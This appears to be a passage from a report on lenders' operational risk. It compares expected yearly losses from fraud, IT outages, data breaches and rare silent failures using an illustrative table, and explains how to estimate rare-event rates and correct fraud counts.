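A lender that ranks problems by frequency may neglect the most expensive ones. The expected yearly loss from a problem is the average number of times it happens per year multiplied by its average cost. The table gives made-up figures for a medium-sized lender. The rates for outages and break-ins are loosely based on the European data, and the others are purely illustrative.

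| Problem | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small application fraud | 200 | $8,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Application altered by staff | 30 | $8,000 | $240,000 |
| Outage of the lender's own IT | 0.35 | $200,000 | $70,000 |
| Outage at a supplier | 0.15 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Break-in with stolen data | 0.05 | $5,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Silent failure | 0.1 | $20,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

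The silent failure happens once in ten years, but its average yearly cost is higher than that of 200 small frauds a year. The $20 million is calculated by assuming 10,000 bad loans, close to the 9,577 overdrafts that the Commonwealth Bank wrongly approved, and a loss to the lender of $2,000 on each after interest. The table includes harm to people wrongly refused loans only where the lender has to compensate them.

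The ranking depends heavily on how often silent failures happen, which nobody knows. If they happen less than once in 12.5 years, the small frauds cost more. A lender can't work out the rate from its own history alone, because even at one failure in ten years it has about a 60% chance of seeing none in five. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n years, its yearly rate is probably below 3/n, so five years without a failure at one lender are consistent with a rate as high as 0.6 a year. If twenty similar lenders each had five years without a failure, they could pool their records and lower that limit to 0.03. This would reduce the expected loss to $600,000 a year or less, but only if the lenders would have noticed a failure.

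To replace the made-up figures, a lender would need:

- the number and size of its loans, and how much it loses on a default
- the rate of false applications in a random sample, with a record of who entered the false figures
- the length of each outage, its origin, and the number of applicants who never came back
- the time its staff take to notice a deliberately planted error
- the cost of past investigations, repairs, compensation and fines

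A lender should correct its fraud count for the cases it misses. If staff find 10 of 50 applications that testers secretly altered, they catch about 20%. If they also found 40 real frauds that year, the true number may be nearer 200. The estimate will be too low if real fraudsters hide their changes better than the testers did.

Outside data on costs mainly cover break-ins. IBM's latest study analysed 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 and found record average costs, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). For major incidents of all kinds, the European Supervisory Authorities found that about half of the reports listed a cost of zero or under €1,000, and another 15% left the cost blank. Compared with those figures, $200,000 for an outage looks high. But the rules require firms to include staff time spent on an incident,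 and the authorities suspect many of the zeros are reporting mistakes.
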